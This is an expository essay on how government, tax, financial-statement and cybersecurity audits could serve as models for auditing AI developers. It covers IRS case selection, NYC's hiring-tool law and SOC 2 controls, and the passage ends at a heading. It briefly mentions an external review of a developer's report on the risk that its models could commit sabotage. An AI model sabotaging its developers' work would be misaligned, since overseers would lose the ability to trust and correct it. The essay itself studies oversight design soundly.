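# Government and corporate audits as models for auditing AI systems

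## What an audit is, and two meanings of "auditing an algorithm"

An audit is a systematic examination that compares evidence about an organisation or system with stated criteria and reports the result to someone who relies on it. Legislatures use audits to find out how ministries spend public money, and tax authorities use them to check what people and firms declare. Investors expect a listed company's accounts to include an auditor's opinion. Many businesses want an audit of a supplier's computer security before they hand over customer data. Over the past decade, researchers and officials have proposed similar audits of artificial intelligence (AI), most recently of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. How far existing audits can serve as a model depends on how each of their parts works and whether AI has an equivalent.

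### The parts of an audit

National audit offices share a rulebook, *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), from their international organisation, INTOSAI. Under these principles, an audit has at least three separate parties: the auditor, who carries out the examination; the auditee (INTOSAI's term is "responsible party"), who answers for whatever is being examined; and the intended users, such as a parliament, a board of directors or the general public, who read the report and act on it. The auditor reaches a conclusion by gathering evidence and comparing it with criteria, the benchmarks for that audit, which may come from a law, a contract, a code of practice or the auditee's own policy.

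INTOSAI asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable and neutral, and that users be able to see them. Without the criteria, a reader who is told that a company "passed" learns very little. The subject of the audit must also allow consistent measurement, which is much harder for the safety of an AI system than for a bank balance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that small differences in how testers set up a test, or in which version of a system they access, can change the result substantially.

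INTOSAI distinguishes two kinds of audit engagement. In an attestation engagement, the auditee measures itself and publishes a claim, which the auditor then tests. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses what to measure and measures it. Audits of accounts are always attestation engagements, because management prepares the accounts. Performance audits, which assess whether a government programme works economically, efficiently and effectively, are normally direct reporting engagements.

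Both forms carry over to AI. Developers publish "system cards", which describe a new system's properties and risks, and Brundage and colleagues treat these as the counterpart of financial statements. An auditor could check the card or run new tests. But attestation requires a claim worth testing, and accounting law requires companies to make such claims in a standard form. A developer that says only that it thought about safety before release gives an auditor almost nothing to verify.

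### First, second and third parties

Auditors also classify audits by who carries them out. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, classifies internal audits as first-party and a customer's audit of its supplier as second-party. Third-party audits include certification audits and those required by a statute or regulator.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives AI examples of all three types of audit. A technology company's own ethics team conducts first-party audits. A public body conducts a second-party audit when it tests a facial recognition product for bias as part of buying it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts a third-party audit when it examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

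Another of their third-party examples is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Some people would call such a consultant a third party, while others would deny that anyone the company pays is external. Raji and colleagues conclude that a nominally third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards. This conflict of interest is an old problem in accounting too, and the word "independent" deserves as much suspicion in the title of an AI assessment as it does there.

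### Four families of institutional audit

Four established kinds of audit offer the most useful comparisons with AI audits. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, conducts performance audits that examine federal programmes and end in recommendations. It has also published a framework for auditing AI systems.

A tax audit checks the claims a taxpayer has made in a tax return against tax law. The tax authority picks which returns to audit, can demand records, and bills the taxpayer for any shortfall. The authority is both the auditor and the reader, so the three-party scheme fits only loosely.

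Audits of company accounts serve investors. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, describes how these audits work in the United States. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also a private non-profit, sets the rules for auditors and inspects their firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both boards. An accounting firm tests management's certified claims about the figures and about the company's internal controls, which are the procedures meant to catch errors and misconduct.

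In a cybersecurity compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a company has specified protections in place, such as limits on who can open which files. A common American form is the SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. The provider then shows the report to its customers, who are the main source of pressure to get one.

| Family | Who orders it | Who pays | Criteria | What follows |
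|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government performance audit (GAO) | Usually a congressional committee or a statute | The public, through the GAO's budget | The programme's goals, often set by law, and standards of economy, efficiency and effectiveness | A report with recommendations, which the agency may decline |
| Tax audit | The tax authority | The public, through the authority's budget | Tax law | No change, a refund or a further bill, sometimes with penalties; the taxpayer can appeal |
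| Audit of company accounts | Securities law, for listed companies | The company | Accounting standards | An opinion that investors read with the accounts |
| Cybersecurity compliance audit | Usually customers, sometimes a regulator or an industry body | The company | A security standard or list of controls | A report or certificate, and often a list of gaps to close |

In the two government families, the auditee has no say in who examines it, while in the two commercial families it chooses and hires its own examiner because a law or a customer requires it to hire one. Outside assessment of AI developers, as Brundage and colleagues found it at the end of 2025, resembled the commercial families, except that no law or customer required it. A few developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts written case by case, and the assessors depended on the developers' goodwill for access.

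### The audit study

The term "algorithm audit" also comes from social science. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development who wanted to measure racial discrimination by landlords in the 1970s. Their method, the audit study, is a field experiment in which researchers send matched test cases to a decision-maker and compare how each is treated. The test cases may be fictitious letters or actors who apply in person. In the best-known version, researchers send employers CVs that show equal education and experience, with either "Emily" or "Lakisha" randomly chosen as the name at the top. Because the names are assigned at random, a gap in replies across many employers suggests that the name is the cause.

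An audit study works only if its subjects do not know about it. Researchers therefore work without informed consent, waste some innocent people's time, and often set out to show that their subjects are breaking the law. They usually justify this by arguing that the evidence is important enough to society, but that argument has limits. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studied customer service by sending New York restaurants letters that falsely complained of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

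Sandvig and colleagues proposed turning the method on online platforms. They had an early precedent in SABRE, the airline reservation system that American Airlines owned and had arranged to list its own flights first. In 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. For modern platforms the paper sets out five designs:

- obtaining the code and reading it;
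- asking users what they see, or collecting their search results with their agreement;
- sending automated queries and recording the answers ("scraping");
- running fake accounts that pose as different kinds of user ("sock puppets");
- paying or recruiting many real people to act as testers.

They had little faith in the first design, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate and what an algorithm does depends on the data it processes. Expert programmers disagreed about what Reddit's ranking code did, even for the part Reddit had published. The argument also applies to institutional audits, since auditors with access to a system's internals still need to run the system and observe the results.

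They preferred paid or volunteer testers, largely because researchers who used automated queries or fake accounts risked prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, but platforms have other ways to resist audits. They are likely to do so, because an audit of a search engine is an accusation against one company, which has lawyers, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

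Outsiders of this kind have found things that official testers missed. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards agency's regular face recognition tests had not measured demographic differences before the Gender Shades study, in which academic researchers compared commercial face analysis products across skin colour and sex. But they also observe that such work by academics, journalists and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing. No one commissioned it, and no standard governs how to do it.

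Legislation has begun to combine the two traditions. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) starts from the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed US law, both of which would require platforms to give outside auditors access. It argues that existing methods of auditing from outside have significant limits and do not generalise well across platforms.

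### One hiring tool, examined twice

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each candidate. Researchers in the audit-study tradition would write pairs of equivalent CVs, assign the names at random, submit several thousand through ordinary employers' websites, and compare the scores or the invitations to interview. They would need nothing from the vendor. If "Lakisha" did worse than "Emily", this would be strong evidence of discrimination in the hiring process as applicants experience it. The researchers still wouldn't know whether it came from the vendor's training data or from a cut-off that one employer had chosen, or whether anyone at the vendor had noticed.

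An institutional auditor would begin with a criterion, such as employment discrimination law or the vendor's own published claim that its scores are fair. The auditor would ask for the data behind the tool, the vendor's test results, the record of changes between versions, the complaints file, and an interview with whoever approved the release. This could show that the vendor tested for racial bias but never for bias against disabled applicants, or that it found a problem and released the tool anyway. Testing the tool with matched CVs, however many, would not reveal the second fact. However, the institutional auditor depends on the vendor, which can withhold files or narrow the audit's scope.

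That dependence undermined an audit that HireVue, which sells automated interview assessments, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Job seekers might well have learned more from an unauthorised test with a few hundred matched applicants.

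### Testing a model and auditing its developer

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are numbers adjusted by training on large amounts of data. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, under set conditions. For example, testers might give a model a hundred computer-intrusion tasks and count how many it completes. Most evaluations borrow their technique from the audit study, since testers choose the inputs and study the outputs. When a developer invites testers to evaluate a model before release, they have the developer's consent, as institutional auditors do, but often little of the access those auditors get.

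If a model refuses every request for help with a weapon during such a test, the result does not show whether a thief could copy the weights, whether staff use a version without the refusals, or whether the product on sale runs the version the testers saw. Nor does it show whether managers would have delayed the launch after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly drawing conclusions about the whole from one part. In their account, risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and corporate governance, and a model can do harm without ever being released to the public.

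An auditor who reads only policies and minutes could make the opposite error and certify a well-run company whose model has a dangerous flaw. An evaluation is therefore best treated as one kind of evidence within an audit, much as a warehouse stock count is evidence within an audit of accounts. At the end of 2025, AI had many evaluations but few audits. Outside assessors concentrated on models' capabilities and rarely examined how developers made decisions about safety, and most had only the access of an ordinary user.

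### How the proposal to borrow developed

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), by several dozen authors from companies, universities and research institutes, made an influential case for privileged third-party auditing of AI developers. It starts from the problem that outsiders cannot verify what a developer says about its systems, while the developer has some good reasons for secrecy, including trade secrets, personal data and the danger of misuse. An auditor with secure access to the private material could report on whether the claims are accurate without publishing the material.

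Finance and air travel were their precedents. They sketched four possible forms:

- an independent body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions;
- auditing wholly within government;
- private expert organisations;
- internal audits with partial publication of the results.

They recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund such audits. They acknowledged that no established techniques for auditing AI systems existed, and they did not settle who should pay.

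Raji and colleagues moved from precedent in general to a comparison of particular schemes. They break the design of any audit system into five features:

- target identification and scope: how a scheme picks the auditee and delimits the questions;
- auditor independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate;
- auditor privileges: rights of access and protection against retaliation;
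- professionalisation and conduct standards: rules on method, and accreditation, meaning formal recognition that an auditor is fit to do the work;
- post-audit actions: what the auditor, the auditee or others must do with the results, including disclosure.

They then apply the typology to thirteen American schemes, two of them first-party, one second-party and ten third-party. The schemes cover subjects such as toys, organic food, nursing homes and company accounts. In six of the ten third-party schemes the auditee selects and pays the auditor, and all six require accreditation. Only two of the thirteen make auditors rotate, and their table marks only four as requiring public disclosure. Every scheme gives the auditor some way to get confidential information. They found that AI auditing differed most from the schemes in this respect, and they judged lack of access its most significant weakness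 at the time.

The comparison shows how much audit schemes vary, but not which design works best. Some entries stretch the word "audit", such as a whistleblower programme at the aviation regulator and a system for following up reports of drug side effects. The coding is also open to dispute. The table marks no disclosure duty for company accounts, although the paper notes that anyone can read the audit reports in the SEC's public database. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is selective and largely American, and that the features may interact, so access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. It uses separate studies of each feature as evidence of what works.

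By 2024 the idea had reached the US government. NTIA called financial assurance an "obvious referent" for AI. The suggestions it collected from public comments included an oversight board like the PCAOB and a yearly assessment by listed companies of their controls over AI risk, with an auditor's attestation. PwC, an accounting firm that sells audits, gave one of the warmest endorsements, calling financial reporting a "valuable skeleton" for AI accountability.

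The fullest definition so far is the one Brundage and colleagues gave for frontier AI auditing in January 2026. In such an audit, a third party rigorously verifies a frontier developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

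Compared with the 2020 proposal, the definition puts more weight on outside standards, so a developer cannot avoid scrutiny by making few claims, and it covers the whole company. It also excludes audit studies, which are done from the outside by design. The paper describes such work as valuable but questions whether it can reveal enough about systems whose riskiest versions may never be released.

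They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. The closest work they could cite included a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They placed that review at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Several of them work for METR and other organisations that would supply the audits they recommend. Their proposal also lacks a settled body of standards to audit against, which accountants have. For now, an auditor of a frontier developer has to assemble criteria from the company's own policies, recent legislation and informal best practice.

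## Deciding whom to audit: the example of tax

Securities law requires an accountant to audit every listed company, and customers who want a security report ask their own suppliers for one. A tax authority has to choose whom to audit from far more taxpayers than it could examine. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual statistics. Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026* reports from the same data that, by the end of that year, the IRS had examined 0.36% of the individual returns filed for 2015 to 2023. Yet Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe on time and without enforcement action. Regulators of AI will face a similar shortage of auditors if they try to oversee every system in use, so how the IRS gets this result matters to them.

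### How the IRS finds its cases

The IRS starts with a register of taxpayers, who file under a Social Security number or a similar identifier. Employers and banks use the same number when they report what they paid someone, so the agency can notice when a person hasn't filed as well as when a figure on a return is wrong. If the reports show income for someone who has filed nothing, the IRS can draw up a return from those reports and send a bill. It closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal 2025 and assessed nearly $2.9 billion. The register has gaps, since a person who works for cash and files nothing may not appear in it.

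The next step is matching, in which IRS computers compare what taxpayers declared with reports from employers, banks and other third parties. The IRS received almost 4.6 billion of these reports in fiscal 2024 (IRS, 2025). Staff write to people whose figures disagree. The IRS does not count these cases as audits. It closed 987,460 of them in fiscal 2025, about twice the number of audits, and they produced $5.9 billion in extra tax.

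The IRS cannot use matching to check a plumber's cash takings or a claim that a child lives with the taxpayer, so it relies on risk scores for these. Its best-known model, the Discriminant Function system, estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax on a return significantly, and a high score makes selection more likely. In some programmes an examiner then reads the return and picks the issues to pursue, while in others the selection is automatic. The IRS conducts about 70% of audits by post, and these cover only a few issues. Audit rates rise steeply at the highest incomes. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.9% of people who reported between $1 million and $5 million, and 6.6% of those who reported $10 million or more. The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods secret so that taxpayers cannot arrange their returns to avoid an audit.

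The last component is a programme of random audits, the National Research Program. The IRS sorts returns into groups by features such as income and self-employment, draws a random sample from each group, and has examiners check those returns almost line by line. It uses the results to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the latest full estimate as $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

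The IRS trains its risk score on data from these same random audits. It does not use its ordinary audits for this purpose, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by university researchers and IRS staff. Those audits cover returns that already looked suspicious, so a model trained only on them would be unlikely to discover a kind of evasion that nobody was looking for.

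Even a line-by-line audit misses things, and some examiners find more than others. The IRS compares examiners' results on similar items and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. This adjustment raises its estimate of under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO criticised the agency for never investigating why its examiners seemed to miss so much. The adjustment also cannot reveal evasion that every examiner overlooks. In a pilot on taxpayers with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy households generally identified different potential problems than the regular examiners did.

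The IRS's random audit programme shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 4,000 for 2021. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns to represent the whole population and picked another 2,500 because its machine learning models predicted that an audit would change the tax owed by a large amount. It dropped the old sampling method before it had evaluated the new one. Its projections of the tax gap for 2022 still relied largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

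Ordinary audits are falling too. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* links the drop to staff cuts. FedScoop reported that officials worry fewer audits will yield less data for training the models that help select future audits.

### Why most people pay

Audits on this scale should deter almost nobody, at least in the simplest economic model of evasion. Let *p* be the probability of an audit and *f* the penalty as a share of the evaded tax. Someone who evades one dollar keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p* an auditor finds out, and the evader repays the dollar plus the penalty, ending up *f* worse off than an honest taxpayer. The average gain is therefore

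(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *f* = 1 − *p*(1 + *f*).

If a tax authority audits 1% of returns and charges audited evaders the tax they owe plus a 20% penalty, evaders gain an average of 1 − 0.01 × 1.2 dollars, or 98.8 cents, per dollar of tax evaded. To reduce this gain to zero, the authority would have to audit 83% of returns at the same penalty, or raise the penalty to 99 times the evaded tax at the same audit rate.

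The formula also overstates how effective audits are, because it assumes that an audit always finds the evasion. If audits find only about half of it, as the IRS's adjustment suggests, the gain rises to 99.4 cents.

Most people comply anyway, mainly because the chance of being caught is higher than the audit rate for most income. If an employee leaves a salary off a return, the matching programme can catch it by comparing the return with the employer's report, even without an audit. Suppose matching catches a hidden salary nine times out of ten. The expected gain from evading a dollar is then 1 − 0.9 × 1.2, a loss of 8 cents. Employers also withhold tax from wages before paying them, which leaves less to evade.

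The American figures fit this explanation. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties report substantially all of it, and about 55% when third parties report little or none of it.

The best evidence comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

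According to the working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the audits showed that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported and 37% of the income that they alone reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that only around 2% of income escaped tax. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that letters announcing a high chance of an audit also brought in substantial extra revenue.

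The experiment randomly assigned audits and letters but could not randomly assign third-party reporting. People inclined to cheat may choose self-employment because nobody reports their earnings, which would exaggerate the contrast between 0.3% and 37%. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in honesty alone. Kleven and colleagues concluded that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and much less because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat.

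Third-party reports let a small audit programme achieve more. The IRS can check most wages by computer and reserve its examiners for income that no one else reports. Without those reports, an authority with the same number of examiners would face something closer to the 98.8-cent calculation for every taxpayer.

### What the selection rule looks for

Choosing cases by predicted risk still requires someone to decide which risk to predict. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) show how much that decision can affect racial disparities in audits. They studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers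 with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it, and checked their assumptions against North Carolina voter records, which include race.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Among these claimants, the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black taxpayers and 1.0% of others. The selection was largely automatic and did not use race. The gap remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had under-reported similar amounts.

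To find the cause, they used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing among claimants. They needed random audits because ordinary ones provide no data on the people the IRS chose not to audit. When the simulated model was set to find the largest total under-reporting, it selected 0.45% of Black claimants and 1.71% of others, which reversed the disparity. When it was set to find only overclaimed credits, as the main IRS programme did, it selected 2.84% of Black claimants and 1.09% of others.

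The claimants who owed the most had often hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These claimants were disproportionately not Black. Errors about whether a child met the rules for the credit were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Auditing for total under-reporting would have found more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more because checking a business takes more work than asking for proof of a child's address.

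The IRS accepted the general findings. It told Congress in a letter that it had begun to change how it selected claimants of the credit for audit (IRS, 2023). A year later, its advisers had seen a new risk score but could not tell from the available data whether it would reduce the disparity, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

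### Catching offenders and measuring the population

A tax authority that audits only the most suspicious returns collects more money per audit than it would by choosing returns at random, but it learns little about other taxpayers. Random audits provide information about the whole population, though examiners then spend time on many people who have done nothing wrong.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one programme could do both jobs. They treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population whose true results they already knew. For each year, they used a selection rule to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to "audit" and to estimate the average under-reporting across the population. The rule received the audit results after a delay. They ran each rule on 20 subsamples.

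Their own method sorts returns into bands by predicted yield and draws at random within each band, taking more from the riskier bands. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the estimate can correct for the uneven sampling by, for example, counting a return with a one-in-fifty chance as fifty returns. The table shows two settings of this method beside the two extremes.

| Selection rule | Under-reported tax found | Average error in the population estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
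|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted yield only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Weighted random, set for yield | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Weighted random, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Purely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Giving up about 5% of the yield removed nearly all of the systematic error, but it made the estimate much less steady. With 600 audits a year, a single year's figure could easily be off by a quarter, even though the errors cancelled out on average. An AI regulator that can do only 30 audits a year should not expect a precise national failure rate.

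The simulation also ignores the cost of each audit and the possibility that taxpayers change their behaviour when the selection rule changes. The result that seems most likely to hold elsewhere is that a modest amount of planned randomness has little downside. It lets the authority find out whether its idea of risk is wrong.

### Incident reports and random checks for AI

An AI regulator could copy this sequence by listing the systems in use, collecting reports about them from outsiders, scoring them for risk, and adding a random sample. The score might combine how many people a system affects, how serious a mistake would be, and any changes since the last check. Auditors could examine the randomly chosen systems closely, including a random selection of each system's past decisions, and use the results to correct the score.

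Incident reports are the closest equivalent in AI to third-party information in tax. A hospital might report that a diagnostic tool missed tumours, or a bank might report that criminals used a voice generator to impersonate its customers. Several similar reports about one product would be a good reason to open an audit, even if the developer's own tests had shown nothing unusual.

The comparison with a bank's tax report is weak, though, because incident reports are less complete. Employers report every salary, including those of honest people, so the IRS can check each return against what they report. People file incident reports only after someone has noticed harm and connected it with an AI system. If a fraud detector wrongly blocks people's benefit payments, they may never learn that software made the decision. A lack of reports could mean that a system is safe or that nobody affected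 by it knows it exists.

Much of the reporting that legislators have required also comes from the companies that would be audited. From January 2027, New York State's RAISE Act imposes safety and reporting duties on frontier AI developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the compliance company GLACIS. A developer that reports its own incidents is like a taxpayer filing a return. The reports are useful, but a regulator still needs an independent record to check them against. Cloud companies' records of the computing power they sell might provide one for large training runs, and software vendors' customer lists might show who uses a given product. But these companies don't routinely send such records to AI auditors the way banks send reports to the IRS.

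Risk scores for AI would have the same problem that Elzayn and colleagues found in tax. If a regulator trained a score to predict complaints, the score would direct auditors to consumer chatbots, whose users can see the faults and know where to complain. Tools that rank tenants or job applicants without their seeing it would score low. Random checks would help expose that error, but only if the auditor sampled from a list that included those tools.

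No such list exists for AI in general, and even a single organisation can struggle to compile one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the IRS's inventory of its own AI, which federal rules require it to keep. The inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but 43 of the added uses had begun before the first list came out. One tool for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to appear in the inventory, and several AI tools for building criminal cases were missing altogether.

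Deciding what to count is part of the difficulty. In its 2023 guidance, the government told agencies to include every regression model, a basic statistical technique, but its 2024 guidance did not. Tax law has similar disputes about what counts as income, but it has a century of rulings to settle them. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a similar problem in New York City, which relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools, but that does not show how many are still missing.

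### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits without solving the problem of choosing whom to audit. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race or gender category by dividing its selection rate by that of the category the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

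The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and employers decide whether theirs do. A company whose recruiters glance at a score before rejecting someone may conclude that a human made the decision and that it does not need an audit. It does not have to report that conclusion to the city. A tax system that worked this way would let people decide privately that their income was not taxable, without filing a return or having their employer report what they earned.

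Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required postings. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because the published audits are far from a random sample. An employer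 with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law never applied.

Weak enforcement made it even safer for employers to stay silent. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that judged the responsible city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years. When state auditors made twelve test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators sent only three to the right place, according to the vendor article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

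The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. In the tax model's terms, the city was unlikely to open a case and unlikely to notice a violation when it did. It had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Job applicants could hardly alert the city by complaining if they did not know that a tool had screened them.

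The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better handling of complaints would help somewhat, but tax practice suggests starting from a register of employers, which governments already have from payroll taxes. The city could draw a random sample of large employers, ask each one which software it uses to screen applicants, and require a written reason from any that claims to be outside the law. It could also ask vendors which New York employers license their tools. Local Law 144 requires neither step, and both might need new legislation. Together they would give the city a rough register of employers that use these tools and an independent report from vendors to check it against.

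### When the auditor can examine everyone

Unlike taxpayers, frontier AI developers are few and well known, so a regulator could audit all of them every year. It would gain little from a risk score that ranked one developer against another. It would have more difficulty deciding which of a company's systems to examine, and when.

Two obvious times to audit an AI developer are when it releases a new model and when it first lets its own staff use a model that the public has not seen. A serious incident or the removal of a safeguard would also justify a closer look. A partial precedent for early examination is the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process, in which large companies cooperate with the agency on tax questions before they file.

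A fixed calendar lets a company prepare the parts it knows the auditor will examine and neglect the rest. Following the IRS's split sample, an auditor could instead spend most of its time on the systems and events that look most dangerous and the remainder on items drawn at random, such as a minor update, an internal tool or an ordinary week's safety logs. If the random items turned up as many serious problems as the chosen ones, the auditor would know it had misjudged which systems and events were most dangerous. To draw items at random, the auditor would need a complete list of the company's models and their uses, which only the company can supply.

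Auditing every developer would not by itself strongly deter them from hiding problems. If a yearly audit has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular hidden problem, the developer faces the same odds of being caught as a taxpayer with a one-in-ten chance of a perfect audit. Penalties also cannot deter a developer from hiding mistakes it has not noticed, and many problems will be of this kind. In those cases the audit helps only if the auditor finds the mistake.

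## Setting the criteria: the example of cybersecurity compliance

A tax examiner can compare a return with tax law, which settles most questions about what someone owes. An auditor who has to confirm that a company "is secure" has no equally definite standard, because a patient and well-funded intruder can get into almost any system. Over several decades, accountants, card companies and governments have translated security into lists of requirements that an outsider can check. Auditors would need similar lists for AI to confirm that a system "is safe".

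### One control, from criterion to opinion

Auditors who prepare a SOC 2 report use criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US body for the profession. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. The company being examined chooses which of the five to include.

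One of the security criteria requires a company to remove a user's credentials once that person no longer has authority to use the system. It sets no deadline or method, since a bank and a ten-person start-up will do this differently. Under each criterion, the AICPA adds "points of focus", which suggest what a control might need to address. The revised points include immediately cutting off access for dismissed remote staff, according to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a summary by the accounting firm Wolf & Company. The company then writes its own control, which has to be specific enough to leave a record.

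Suppose a payroll software company writes that its IT team will disable a leaver's accounts within one business day of the leaving date in the personnel system. The examination would then run as follows:

1. Description: management describes the system and its controls, and signs a statement that the description is accurate.
2. Test of design: the auditor asks whether the control would meet the criterion if staff always followed it. If the personnel system leaves out contractors, nobody tells the IT team when a contractor goes, and the design is faulty however diligent the team is.
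3. Test of operation: the auditor gets a list of the 60 people who left during the period, picks 15, and compares each leaving date with the time at which the system logged the account's closure.
4. Exception: one account stayed open for 19 days, and the auditor records this beside the test.
5. Opinion: the auditor decides whether the company met the criterion overall. It helps if nobody used the account during those 19 days and a quarterly review of accounts caught the mistake. One harmless lapse will often leave the opinion intact, while five in 15 probably would not.

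CDCK's *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026) describes an audit of the security controls at CDCK, which hosts online forums. The audit firm Schellman examined the controls for the year to May 2026 and concluded that they had operated effectively "in all material respects", although its tests had found exceptions. The final section contains CDCK's responses to the exceptions, on which Schellman gave no opinion. The report on the software company QuesTek (2026) also ends with management's responses to exceptions. Schellman did not examine the data centres and cloud services that CDCK rents, so its conclusion holds only if their owners' controls work too. A customer who knows only that a supplier "has a SOC 2" does not know whether the auditor found exceptions or which services it left out.

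Sometimes an auditor has nothing to test for a criterion. The software company minware (2025) stated that its controls for the criterion on wiping data from equipment before disposal never operated in the year to September 2025 because no occasion arose.

CDCK's report is a Type II, which covers both the design of the controls and their operation over a period. A Type I report covers only the design, on a single date. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a Type I report on the platform where METR, the non-profit AI evaluator, runs its tests. The auditor concluded in December 2025 that the controls had been suitably designed on 1 August, provided that they operated effectively, which the auditor had not tested. For example, METR describes a quarterly review of who has access to what. For a Type II report on a full year, an auditor would expect evidence of four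 such reviews. This difference matters to developers because METR's confidential data can include the existence of models they have not announced.

### The same rule in other schemes

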